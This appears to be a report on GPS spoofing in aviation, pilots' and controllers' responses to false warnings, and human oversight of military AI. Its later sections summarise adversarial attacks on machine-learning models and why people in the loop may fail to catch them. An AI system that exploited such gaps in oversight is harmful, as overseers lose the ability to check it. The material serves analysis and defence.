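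Spoofing on this scale began in the second half of 2023. A year later OPSGROUP, an association for people in international flight operations, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials to study it. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) found that spoofed flights rose from an average of 300 a day in the first half of 2024 to 1,500 a day that summer. The report calls this a 500% increase, but it is 400%. CANSO, the air traffic control industry's association, attributes a figure of 3,000 a day to the same report in its *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026). That figure covers jamming as well as spoofing, which may explain the difference.

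Very few of these aircraft were intended targets. States interfere with satellite signals because of regional conflicts, and airliners fly through the affected areas. OPSGROUP found no example of a direct attack on a civilian aircraft, and IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference. The figures therefore come from interference in which nobody chose the aircraft or the moment. An attacker who chose both could probably do more damage with the same signals.

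In July, EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin on interference and added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when it happens. EASA now describes jamming and spoofing as increasingly severe and sophisticated.

### What stops working

Jamming is usually a simpler problem for a crew than spoofing because they can tell that the signal has gone. Inertial sensors and ground beacons can take over en route navigation, and most airports still have an approach that doesn't need satellites. Some functions have no such replacement. According to OPSGROUP, without GPS the terrain warning system can no longer look ahead, runway overrun protection is unavailable, and the aircraft stops broadcasting its position.

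Spoofing does more damage because the GPS receiver passes false data to other aircraft systems. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that use GPS, and crews currently have no way to isolate the receiver from them. For example, a false time changes the aircraft's clock. The ground system then receives messages that seem to come from the past or the future and may end the text connection, so pilots and controllers have to return to voice radio.

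Controllers' own equipment can fail in a similar way. In August 2024, at a control centre near a conflict zone, every aircraft on one controller's screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared. CANSO reports that three of the centre's five radars had been using satellite time. Engineers disconnected the satellite antennas and switched the radars to their internal clocks, which were adjusted manually.

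Controllers in the same region filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, 799 of them about spoofing. The table shows some of the effects, and one event can appear in several rows.

| Reported effect | Reports |
|---|---|
| Controller had to give navigational help | 513 |
| Aircraft's map display showed the wrong position | 45 |
| Aircraft left its cleared route sideways | 41 |
| Terrain warning sounded | 32 |
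| TCAS problem | 24 |
| Aircraft climbed without clearance | 9 |
| Aircraft diverted | 6 |
| Crew abandoned takeoff on the runway | 3 |

Most of these events add to controllers' workload without endangering anyone. But if several aircraft lose an input and need headings at once, the controller has less time to watch other traffic and can become overloaded. The TCAS problems are harder to explain, because TCAS measures the distance to other aircraft itself. OPSGROUP says spoofing doesn't affect TCAS's normal functions for traffic within about 40 nautical miles, while IATA lists loss of TCAS among the possible effects.

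OPSGROUP published similar counts from an unnamed centre, which had 2,021 reports from January to July 2024, 36 of which included terrain warnings. This may well be the same centre. If so, someone must have reclassified some events, because CANSO's total for the whole year is only 32. The two sets of figures therefore don't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Losing satellite navigation is most serious when the weather is bad and the air traffic controller doesn't understand the problem. On 25 December 2024, the crew of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 lost GPS to interference on the way to Grozny, Russia, where there was dense fog, and received a false terrain warning. Without GPS they couldn't make a satellite-based approach, and they asked for one using a ground beacon. After an unsuccessful attempt, they told the controller again that both GPS receivers had failed, and the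 controller told them to expect a satellite-based approach. The crew decided to turn back. As the aircraft left the area, a missile struck it, and 38 people died in the resulting crash, according to CANSO.

### From a false position to a false terrain warning

A terrain warning system has a basic part and an enhanced part, and spoofing affects only the enhanced one. The basic part uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below the aircraft. It works without satellites but gives little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. The enhanced part gives the crew more time by locating the aircraft on a stored map and checking the terrain along its path.

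If the satellite position fails, the enhanced part can take its horizontal position from the inertial sensors, but it still uses GPS altitude to calculate the aircraft's height. Suppose an airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet over hills 3,000 feet high, and a spoofed receiver gives an altitude close to sea level. The software has the correct height for the hills and subtracts it correctly from the false altitude, so it places the aircraft about 3,000 feet below the hilltops and issues a "pull up" warning.

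The warning may come long after the aircraft has left the affected area. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases in which receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. OPSGROUP adds that a receiver can appear normal again while it still holds false data, and that the terrain warning system may not work properly even after the real signal returns. Many pilots also wrongly believed that setting the flight management computer to ignore GPS would protect the terrain warning system, which continues to receive the false data.

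Pilots learn to respond to a terrain warning at once, which can put them in the path of other aircraft. In June 2024, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed to 37,400 after such a warning before descending. Another aircraft was coming the opposite way at 38,000 feet, so the climb broke the required 1,000-foot separation. Two months earlier, a crew on approach in clear weather had climbed to 6,500 feet, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000, and no other aircraft happened to be above them. CANSO considers these fast, unannounced climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control.

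A false terrain warning can also stop TCAS from issuing resolution advisories, because terrain warnings have priority while the crew respond to them. The aircraft is then climbing unexpectedly, possibly towards other traffic, without the advisories that would normally tell its crew how to avoid it. The suppression attack in the laboratory also stopped these advisories, but the attacker had to send a command to TCAS itself, whereas here one false altitude both misleads the terrain warning system and stops the advisories.

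### Warnings that crews stop believing

Repeated false warnings do lasting harm even when they don't cause an unnecessary climb. OPSGROUP found that by September 2024 they had become so common that crews distrusted them and reacted late. It feared that crews would also take genuine warnings less seriously. Some warnings continued until landing because the crew could not silence them. Pilots also reported that they missed valid messages about other systems among the many that spoofing caused.

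Training alone may not restore trust, because false terrain warnings could far outnumber genuine ones on spoofed flights. In the region that CANSO describes, there were 32 terrain warnings for 799 spoofing reports, or about 4%. The true share is probably lower, since crews often don't report uneventful spoofing. If we assume that one flight in 100,000 receives a genuine warning, false warnings on spoofed flights would outnumber genuine ones by about 4,000 to one, or 400 to one if the true share were a tenth as large. Crews who doubted a warning on these flights would nearly always be right, and that experience would make them more likely to doubt a genuine one.

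Switching off an affected system can be a sensible response to spoofing. OPSGROUP advises crews to discuss before departure when they would use terrain override, a switch that inhibits the look-ahead warnings. At airports inside spoofing areas, it also tells them to turn off the GPS receiver before aligning the inertial sensors, so that the alignment does not use a false position. This advice does not replace the instructions of airlines and manufacturers, some of which require a strict response to every terrain warning. Crews lose the protection of the look-ahead function while the override is in use, but without the override they may have to fly an approach with false "pull up" warnings sounding.

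About 70% of the nearly 2,000 flight crew who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on safety as very high or extreme. Crew who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how widespread distrust is among pilots generally. Simulator studies of how pilots act on such doubts are better evidence.

### Learned systems that use the same inputs

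A neural network that needs the aircraft's position can't get it when the receiver loses it. Runway overrun warnings have this dependence, and OPSGROUP lists them among the systems that become unavailable or give false warnings during spoofing. A false position can make the remaining runway look too long, just as a false stored length can. A learned system, too, could remain faulty after the interference ends, as happened in the experiments on engine life.

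Experience with conventional equipment is less useful for predicting what a learned system does when an input is missing. Engineers who write rules usually specify a response, such as a failure message. A neural network produces a number for any set of inputs, including ones unlike anything in its training. Suppose a network estimates stopping distance partly from ground speed, and the surrounding software stores a missing speed as zero. The network will still produce an estimate, probably a very short distance, without any warning. Checking for missing values before the network runs would prevent this, but it would not catch a false speed that looked normal.

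The terrain warning system's rate of false warnings doesn't apply to a learned system either. That rate depends on how the equipment uses altitude and recovers from bad data, and a learned system might be better or worse at both. False warnings from a learned system would probably affect trust in the same way.

Learned systems could also make some of this interference less harmful. Camera-based landing guidance can see the runway without a satellite signal, so it could serve as a backup when GNSS fails. It would help less if the software used the satellite position to decide which runway to look for. CANSO warns that automation is tending to rely more on GNSS over the long term, even in systems meant to protect against its failure.

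## What crews and controllers do when they return to manual work

When a warning system fails, or its users stop believing it, they have to do its work themselves. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how 30 airline pilots respond by giving them false warnings and a false landing signal in a flight simulator. The simulated equipment was conventional, as was the autopilot that disconnected on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. There seems to be no comparable study of pilots who lose a system based on machine learning, so this section relies on these cases instead.

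### From noticing a fault to flying by hand

Crews and controllers return to manual work in five steps: they notice that something is wrong, find the system responsible, switch it off, rebuild a picture of the situation from other sources, and do the task by hand. A crew might have to do this if an attacker transmitted a copy of the glideslope that led to a point two kilometres too far along the runway. The glideslope is one of two radio beams that an instrument landing system sends from the ground. It gives the angle of descent, and the other beam, the localizer, is used to line the aircraft up with the runway.

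No alarm sounds, because the aircraft is following a steady three-degree path. Five nautical miles from the proper touchdown point, the aircraft should be about 1,590 feet up, but on the false path it is about 350 feet higher. A pilot who compares height with distance can notice this. Otherwise the first clear sign may be the lights beside the runway, which change colour with the angle of approach and will all show white.

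The crew then have to decide what is at fault. If they suspect the altimeter, they may keep following the false beam. If they suspect the whole landing system, they also give up the localizer, which still works. They can select another aid in seconds, but they need to prepare a new approach, check their fuel and find out where the other traffic is before they can fly the approach with that aid or by eye.

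Smith and colleagues concluded that diagnosis was the critical step. Pilots learn procedures for many faults, and the aircraft's computers usually show a message identifying the fault. The attacks came without such messages, and pilots pointed out that no checklist exists for false TCAS alerts. A learned system could be even harder to diagnose, because a wrong output from a neural network has the same form as a correct one.

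### Thirty Airbus pilots under attack

The pilots were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to larger Airbus types. Median commercial experience was 19 years for the captains and 4.5 years for the first officers. Each pilot flew alone on four flights of about half an hour, all between the same two airports and in the same weather. The first flight was practice, and each of the other three included one attack. The experimenter pressed buttons on request and passed on air traffic control messages, but gave no advice.

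In the terrain warning test, a false "pull up" alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham. It imitated interference with the radio altimeter, which the basic part of the system uses, rather than with satellite navigation. Twenty pilots abandoned the landing, most of them within 100 feet of the alarm, and said they had done so automatically because procedure required it. The other ten landed, and seven of them recognised the alarm as false. On the second approach, the alarm sounded at a greater height, and only one of the 20 went around again. Eight landed with the alarm sounding, and 11 switched the system off.

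The paper reports that 12 pilots in total switched off the terrain warning, but its interview results imply 18. The lower figure is more likely because it fits an earlier account of the experiment. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) reported that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases. That matches 23 of 60 flights, 12 for terrain warning and 11 for TCAS.

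The collision avoidance attack sent up to ten false aircraft towards each flight. Pilots followed an average of 4.5 resolution advisories, climbing and descending steeply, before they turned the advisories off. Fifteen left TCAS showing only traffic warnings, and eleven ended with it in standby, where it doesn't detect other aircraft. Three kept the advisories on because they thought it too risky to lose them, and one didn't know the simulator allowed them to be turned off. Six pilots also changed height or course on their own initiative to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to the departure airport.

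Most of the pilots had realised by then that the traffic was false. It moved oddly, it kept coming, and the controller could not see it. Knowing this didn't help them decide what to do, and they were less confident in their decisions than they were under the other two attacks.

The false glideslope led 26 pilots to abandon their first approach, on average at 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown. The cloud base was around 1,000 feet, so many of them had probably just seen the runway. The other four saw they were too high and corrected by eye. For later attempts, nine pilots chose a satellite-based approach, eight used the localizer without the glideslope, six flew by eye, two asked for radar guidance from the ground and one used a radio beacon. A false glideslope alone could therefore delay a landing but not prevent it. A better-equipped attacker might also jam the satellite signals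 that nine pilots used.

The table shows how many of the 30 pilots gave each answer after the flights.

| Answer | Collision avoidance | Terrain warning | Glideslope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload increased significantly | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| At least some distrust of the system | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| The attack made the aircraft less safe | 28 | 14 | 19 |
| Would act the same way in a real aircraft | 30 | 27 | 28 |

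Of the 26 who had reduced TCAS's alerts, only four would have trusted it again later in the flight, and none of those who switched off the terrain warning would have trusted that again. Many of this second group said they knew where they were and that the ground was flat, so they saw little risk in doing without the warning, though the same decision could be fatal among mountains.

Most of the pilots felt limited by the simulator, mainly because they had no second pilot and the controls were not those of an Airbus. They had also volunteered for a study they knew was about cyber attacks, so they were probably quicker to suspect interference than a crew on an ordinary flight. All of them faced the attacks in the same order. If the interview questions followed that order, the terrain alarm came last, which may help explain why a third of them ignored it straight away. The three who said they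 would act differently in a real aircraft would have gone around instead of landing.

The experimenter also conducted the interviews, which may have influenced the pilots' answers, so their actions are better evidence than their ratings. Neither shows how long distrust lasts, because each pilot faced each attack on only one flight.

### When to stop obeying a warning

A pilot who hears a warning can make two mistakes, obeying a false one or ignoring a true one. Let p be the probability that the warning is false, Lf the loss from obeying a false warning and Lm the loss from ignoring a true one. Obeying costs p·Lf on average, and ignoring costs (1 − p)·Lm. Obeying is therefore cheaper as long as

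p < Lm / (Lm + Lf).

If Lm is 1,000 and Lf is 1, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so the pilot should obey even if 999 warnings out of 1,000 are false. The rough estimate in the previous section was that during satellite interference there are between 400 and 4,000 false terrain warnings for every genuine one. At this threshold, crews should still obey at the low end of that range but not at the high end, so the right response depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

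It also depends on the losses. Smith and colleagues estimated that abandoning a landing in a Boeing 737 burns about $77 of extra fuel, and that the second approach costs another $139. These figures suggest that the ratio of the loss from a crash to the loss from an unnecessary go-around is far above 1,000. But an unnecessary climb can also be dangerous. If one such climb in 100,000 led to a collision as bad as the crash that the warning is meant to prevent, the ratio could not exceed 100,000.

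The probability p must reflect everything the pilot knows. Suppose false warnings outnumber genuine ones by 400 to one, and the pilot can see flat ground ahead, a view that is ten times as likely when the warning is false. The odds that the warning is false rise to 4,000 to one, and ignoring it now has the lower expected loss. Five of the pilots who landed through the terrain alarm said they could do so because the weather was good. In cloud, climbing would have been the right choice under the same rule.

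Habituation, by contrast, makes people respond less and less to a signal that keeps proving false, however serious the consequences of missing a true one. One pilot described the TCAS attack as "crying wolf". But a count of false alarms is weak evidence that the next one will be false. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of identical results, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next warning is genuine after n false ones. That chance is still one in six after four false advisories, and p, the chance that the warning is false, would not reach 1,000/1,001 until after the 999th.

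The pilots in the simulator had better evidence than a count, because they knew how rare advisories normally are. Some said they see one a year at most. For someone who flies 700 hours a year, that is one in 1,400 half-hours, so ten false advisories in a half-hour flight outnumber the genuine ones expected in that time by about 14,000 to one. Turning the advisories off was the right decision if missing a genuine one is 1,000 times as bad as following a false one, but the wrong decision if it is 100,000 times as bad. The pilots who turned them off and the three who refused may have weighed these losses differently.

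When an attack ends, the probability of a false warning returns to normal, and under the rule the pilot should obey the next warning at once. But a habit of doubt, like the one OPSGROUP found among crews exposed to satellite interference, may last much longer. An attacker can also exploit the rule by deliberately raising the probability of a false warning. Crews who follow the rule and ignore warnings are then as exposed to a genuine threat as crews who ignore them out of habit.

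### Fading skill and lost awareness

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people may be least able to take over from an automated system when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, including failures that nobody foresaw. The automation then deprives those people of the practice they would need. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks.

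According to Bainbridge, the skill that fades most is the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, but after years of only monitoring may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. It is then hard to tell whether the swings in the process come from the original fault or from the corrections. She also worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

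Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process, and researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects doesn't have that time. Watching the automation is a poor substitute for doing the work, because people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to offset.

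The same argument explains some overreliance on automation. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. An attacker then needs only to produce an output that seems acceptable, which is easier than producing one that would survive a full check.

Relying too little on a system also causes problems. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which people did worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an imaginary AI that suggests landing sequences to controllers. If its suggestions take too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore them all, or accept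 them without understanding them. The example illustrates a method for finding such risks during design and is not evidence of how often either happens.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and the machines she had in mind are no longer in use, but later experiments support part of it. Smith and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2017 in which pilots struggled with well-known stall recovery procedures when the stall came in unexpected conditions. They also cite a 2018 study in which pilots were less able to monitor the flight during an attack on ground-based navigation, though warnings helped. Pilots are regularly tested on stall recovery, however, so the stall results are better evidence about the effects of surprise than about lack of practice. More of the usual practice might not help much if pilots know what is coming.

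In the A320 study, 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for cyber attacks would be valuable, though their answers may have been influenced by speaking to the person who had just run the simulator. Some also warned that careless training could teach pilots to distrust or ignore their systems.

### Air France Flight 447

On 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the copilots had to fly by hand, although no attacker or learned system was involved.

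The copilot who took the controls made large movements from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators attributed these excessive movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The other copilot said after 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. They had no high-altitude training in that procedure or in manual flying.

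The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By the time the reading was correct again, the aircraft had climbed and lost about 50 knots. Soon afterwards the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A genuine stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and the copilot kept pulling the nose up.

The stall warning stopped when the aircraft was so deep in the stall that the speed measurements became invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

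AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators as finding that, in the first minute, the crew's failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse "until the total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The autopilot had switched itself off and the copilots had noticed the problem immediately, but they failed to diagnose it or to fly the aircraft properly by hand. The A320 pilots did both, in easier conditions.

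Other crews flying the same family of aircraft had lost their airspeed readings to ice and kept control, so the accident was not the normal result of such a failure. But an attack that caused a sudden disconnection could also end within half a minute and still leave the crew in a situation they could not recover from.

### Controllers, traffic and crew size

There is less evidence on air traffic controllers who lose automated tools. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) used simulated air traffic control to test whether workload, fatigue and trust in the automation predict how well people perform when it stops working. If such predictions are reliable, software could return some work to controllers before a failure, while they are still alert enough to handle it. Results from this kind of simulation apply less well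 to a real control centre, where colleagues can help.

The controllers who dealt with satellite interference worked in real centres, but they had lost accurate data rather than a tool that made decisions for them. They were therefore still practised in the work they had to do.

High workload can make a controller miss an opportunity even when no equipment fails. Larwood and colleagues based their imaginary system on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft with a fuel emergency could have landed earlier. British investigators said the controller missed the chance because he or she "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario".

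When a tool fails, the controller has more work to do for each aircraft, so the failure matters more in heavy traffic. Suppose each aircraft takes 30 seconds of a controller's time every ten minutes without a tool, and 15 seconds with one that finds conflicts and suggests solutions. The controller can handle at most 20 aircraft by hand and 40 with the tool. If there are 18 when the tool fails, the controller becomes very busy but can cope. If there are 30, the controller has 15 minutes of work to do every ten minutes. Neighbouring controllers can hold back new traffic, but the aircraft already there still need instructions, and their fuel limits how long they can wait.

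Greater efficiency is one of the main reasons for automating air traffic control, so planners may be tempted to use the extra capacity. In an older review, the National Academies warned planners against changes that would destroy the system's ability to recover from failures without an accident. They also noted that controllers' skills were increasingly making up for old and unreliable equipment. This is the best argument for manual control as a fallback because it had worked for years in real traffic, but those controllers still did most of the work by hand every day.

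The A320 study supports the same argument for pilots, because all 30 handled the attacks without a major incident. They had other landing aids, a familiar kind of flight and, in most cases, a good view of the runway. None of them faced two attacks at once.

Crew size may matter as much as traffic. In an airliner, one pilot can fly while the other reads the checklist and talks to the controller. The pilots who flew the simulator said the lack of a second crew member was one of its main limitations. Smith and colleagues tested no two-pilot crews for comparison, so their results don't show that one pilot would be unsafe. Flight 447 also shows that two pilots, and then three, can fail to understand a problem together. But if an airline replaced the second pilot with an AI assistant, an attacker who disabled the assistant would leave one person to find the fault, fly the aircraft and talk to the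 controller.

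## How the attacks change the decision loop

Most of the Airbus pilots in the simulator worked out that the traffic around them was false, but this took time, and many were still unsure what to do. Boyd's loop helps explain both problems, because an error at one stage carries over into the next. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) argues that an adversary who attacks observation or orientation can create the conditions for disastrous decisions and actions. Decision support is used mostly at these two early stages. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), military systems mainly sort raw intelligence and combine it into a picture of the situation.

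### What goes wrong at each stage

False or missing inputs affect observation. Crews usually notice when a satellite signal disappears, but a false position looks like a real one. Missing information can be just as hard to notice, as when a patch hid parked aircraft from a learned detector.

Orientation fails when people or software notice an object but misunderstand it. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which small changes to radar images made machine-learning models misidentify military vehicles up to 64% of the time. The attackers did not need to know how the models worked.

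Lost trust also affects orientation. Boyd's diagram of the loop in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* includes previous experience as part of orientation, so a run of false warnings can change how a crew understands the next one, even after the equipment has recovered. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) describes a similar pattern in deliberate influence campaigns, where long conditioning makes a later, short disruption more likely to succeed. It offers a framework without measuring the effect, but crews' slow reactions to terrain warnings after months of satellite spoofing fit the pattern.

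Wrong advice affects the decision itself, most directly in a resolution advisory, which a crew can do little more than accept or refuse. *Cognitive Warfare* lists overconfidence and hesitation among the effects an attacker may want at this stage. False output tends to produce overconfidence if it looks plausible and hesitation if it looks suspicious.

Action can then come too late or be an unnecessary manoeuvre. Boyd's diagram also has a link directly from orientation to action, without an explicit decision. Trained reactions follow this link, as when pilots in the simulator automatically abandoned a landing in response to a false terrain alarm. An attacker who can set off such an alarm does not have to convince the pilot that the manoeuvre is needed.

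The manoeuvre also changes what other people observe. When an airliner climbed towards an oncoming aircraft because of a false terrain warning, the controller and the other crew had to deal with a real conflict, although their own equipment had given them no false information.

### Fast and wrong, or right and late

In a hypothetical example, a crew has 40 seconds to resolve a conflict. One cycle of the loop takes 10 seconds with decision support and 25 seconds by hand. If the support goes wrong, the crew needs 15 seconds to recognise the fault before starting a manual cycle.

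| Crew | First action | Cycles completed in 40 seconds | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support works | After 10 seconds | 4 | Correct |
| Support gives false advice, and the crew don't notice | After 10 seconds | 4 | False |
| Support fails, and the crew start looking for the fault at once | After 40 seconds | 1 | Correct |
| No support from the start | After 25 seconds | 1 | Correct |

The deceived crew act as quickly as the crew with working support. If the false advice is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, they will lose 750 feet in 30 seconds. Their three extra cycles don't help, because the same false data enters each one, and repeating the loop corrects a mistake only if a new observation can contradict the old one.

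The crew who detect the fault finish their first cycle just as time runs out, so they cannot check whether their action worked. If recognition took 20 seconds instead of 15, they would act five seconds too late. Even if they recognized the fault instantly, they would have time for only one manual cycle, with 15 seconds to spare. If recognition still took 15 seconds, they would have to halve the manual cycle to 12.5 seconds to fit in two.

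A crew that first believes the false advice and then doubts it is in the worst position. If doubt sets in after two cycles, the crew has 20 seconds left and needs 40. A simple response agreed in advance may then be more useful than a correct diagnosis.

Real crews don't go through the stages this neatly. Two pilots can look for the fault while flying the aircraft, and a good view out of the window can make the diagnosis almost immediate.

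### Boyd and the race for speed

Much military writing treats the loop as a race. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces this view to Boyd's early work on dogfights. Over the next two decades, Boyd increasingly emphasized orientation and came to think that a real advantage came from disrupting the opponent's understanding. He noted in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, one of his last briefings, that orientation shapes observation, decision and action.

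In *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney (2025), one of Boyd's close associates, objects to the emphasis on raw speed. He imagines two opponents. One spends months convincing the other that an attack will come at a certain place, checks that the deception is working, and then attacks somewhere else. The deceived side has the faster loop, so it moves sooner in the wrong direction. Spinney considers the slower side quicker because it controlled the pace of events.

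Spinney compares this with the Allied deception before D-Day. A commenter on the article doubts that the deception changed German deployments much and blames Hitler's command arrangements for some of the delay. The argument does not depend on that example, because for the deceived crew in the table, too, acting faster only means taking the wrong action sooner.

The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) argues that disrupting an opponent's loop depends as much on timing as on speed. This is consistent with the simulated attack on a reinforcement learning agent, in which well-timed interference did as much damage as constant interference.

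Spinney's objection is right about Boyd, but it applies less well to civil aviation. In a battle, each side's actions largely determine how much time the other has. When two airliners converge, their distance and speed set the deadline. A crew that understands the situation perfectly after 45 seconds is too late if it had only 40. If the crew decides before the deadline, any time left over is more useful for checking the decision than for deciding again.

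### The military dispute over autonomy

Raska worries most that militaries will hand orientation to software. Machine-learning models already combine data from many sensors and suggest what it means, and he expects future systems to make more of the decisions and carry them out with little human involvement. He thinks such systems may work well in controlled conditions but fail when an enemy surprises or deceives them. False data from an enemy could lead them to choose the wrong targets, escalate a conflict or pass errors from one machine to another.

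Raska calls the result a "digital fog of war", in which commanders have plenty of information but can't tell where it came from or why the software reached its conclusion. More data would not help them unless they could question the software and override it. He acknowledges that fully AI-driven loops are still largely theoretical, and he reports no experiments, so he identifies a risk but doesn't show how large it is.

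Supporters of autonomy can point to 2023 flight tests in which learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Strauss's *Up to Speed* (2024) notes that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI.

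The supporters cite cost and skill as well as speed. Browne and colleagues, US Air Force officers who oppose heavy reliance on autonomy, describe this case fairly. Commanders could risk cheap aircraft without pilots where they would not risk a crew. Engineers could copy a skill that one aircraft had learned to all the others, and the software might discover tactics that no human had thought of.

The best figures on decision speed come from battle planning. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a simulated combat exercise in which AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. In the best system, 97% of the plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. These are the Air Force's own early results, and they compare the best software with typical human performance. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts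 Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that in an earlier exercise, which involved matching weapons to targets, the software was much faster than people but only about as accurate. Neither account mentions an attempt to deceive the software.

Browne and colleagues explain why good average results may not carry over to combat. KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than people do, lost more than 97% of its games to opponents using a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses. They also point out that the X-62A received an uninterrupted, high-quality feed of its opponent's position. The dogfights therefore tested decision and action but skipped most of observation and orientation, which an enemy would probably attack. The aircraft also could not take off, set up the fight or land by itself. An Air Force press release said nobody touched the controls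 during one flight, but the service corrected it after the officers asked about it.

Their other objections concern perception and training data. Autonomous systems still misread ordinary surroundings, and combat pilots have to work from sensors that contradict each other. An air force can't collect complete data on a future war in peacetime, because it doesn't know what tactics the enemy will use. People can be taught to improvise, whereas a model often does badly when conditions differ from its training.

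The Air Force's partial answer is to have a pilot in a nearby fighter supervise the autonomous aircraft. Browne and colleagues reply that an enemy could shoot down the supervising fighter and remove several aircraft from the battle at once. Jamming could also take the autonomous aircraft out of the battle, without deceiving any model. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the aircraft would by default return to base if they lost communications.

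The officers' criticism of what the flight tests left out is well supported, but their claim that these problems are closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles is harder to defend. They wrote in 2025 that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully, but by then the company was already selling driverless rides in several American cities. Waymo's success suggests that perception can improve more than the officers expected, though it does not answer their objection about attacks, because city streets have no enemy trying to deceive the car. Their recommendation doesn't depend on the problems being close to insurmountable. They want the Air Force to buy only enough aircraft for experiments until the technology has worked in realistic combat conditions, including against deception.

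### Whether a person in the loop will catch an attack

Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommends keeping people in the loop, where they approve the system's actions, or on it, where they supervise and can step in. He writes that people working with AI can recognise an attack and guide the system back to appropriate behaviour. His argument closely follows a 2020 article by the philosopher David Danks in IEEE Spectrum. Danks pointed out that changes that cause errors in a model usually don't affect people. For example, a picture of a turtle altered so that software classifies it as a rifle still looks like a turtle to a person. But Danks only hoped that people would notice an attack, and he described cases in which they could not. Alhajjar omits most of these reservations, and neither article tests the idea.

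A person can catch an attack only with information that the attack has not also changed. The pilots who were shown a false glideslope in the simulator could check it against their height and the view outside. An intelligence analyst may have no such check. Danks warned that some sensors do part of the analysis themselves and may not keep the original image, in which case the analyst sees only the software's conclusion. A second display doesn't help if it takes its data from the same source, or if the attacker can alter it too, as in the Boeing 737 demonstration.

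The person also needs time to check the AI's output. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, considers human involvement one of the main protections against these attacks but warns that it may sacrifice the speed that made AI attractive. How much speed is lost depends on the task. In the battle-planning exercise, a commander could spend five minutes checking a plan generated in one minute and still finish in about a third of the time people took to make one. In the invented 40-second conflict, adding a 15-second check to a 10-second cycle brings it to 25 seconds, as slow as working by hand.

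More options can make checking harder. In the weapon-matching exercise, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds to check each solution. A commander would look at only the few that the software ranked highest, so an attacker who changed the ranking could hide the best options.

Even with good information and enough time, people need a reason to doubt the system's answer. Browne and colleagues note that models under attack often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Feldman and colleagues argue that regular use builds trust until people hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. They cite the Patriot missile system in Iraq, where such trust contributed to attacks on friendly forces, although no adversary had tampered with the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people who are formally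 in the loop often defer to flawed advice under time pressure, or when it is unclear whether they have the authority to intervene.

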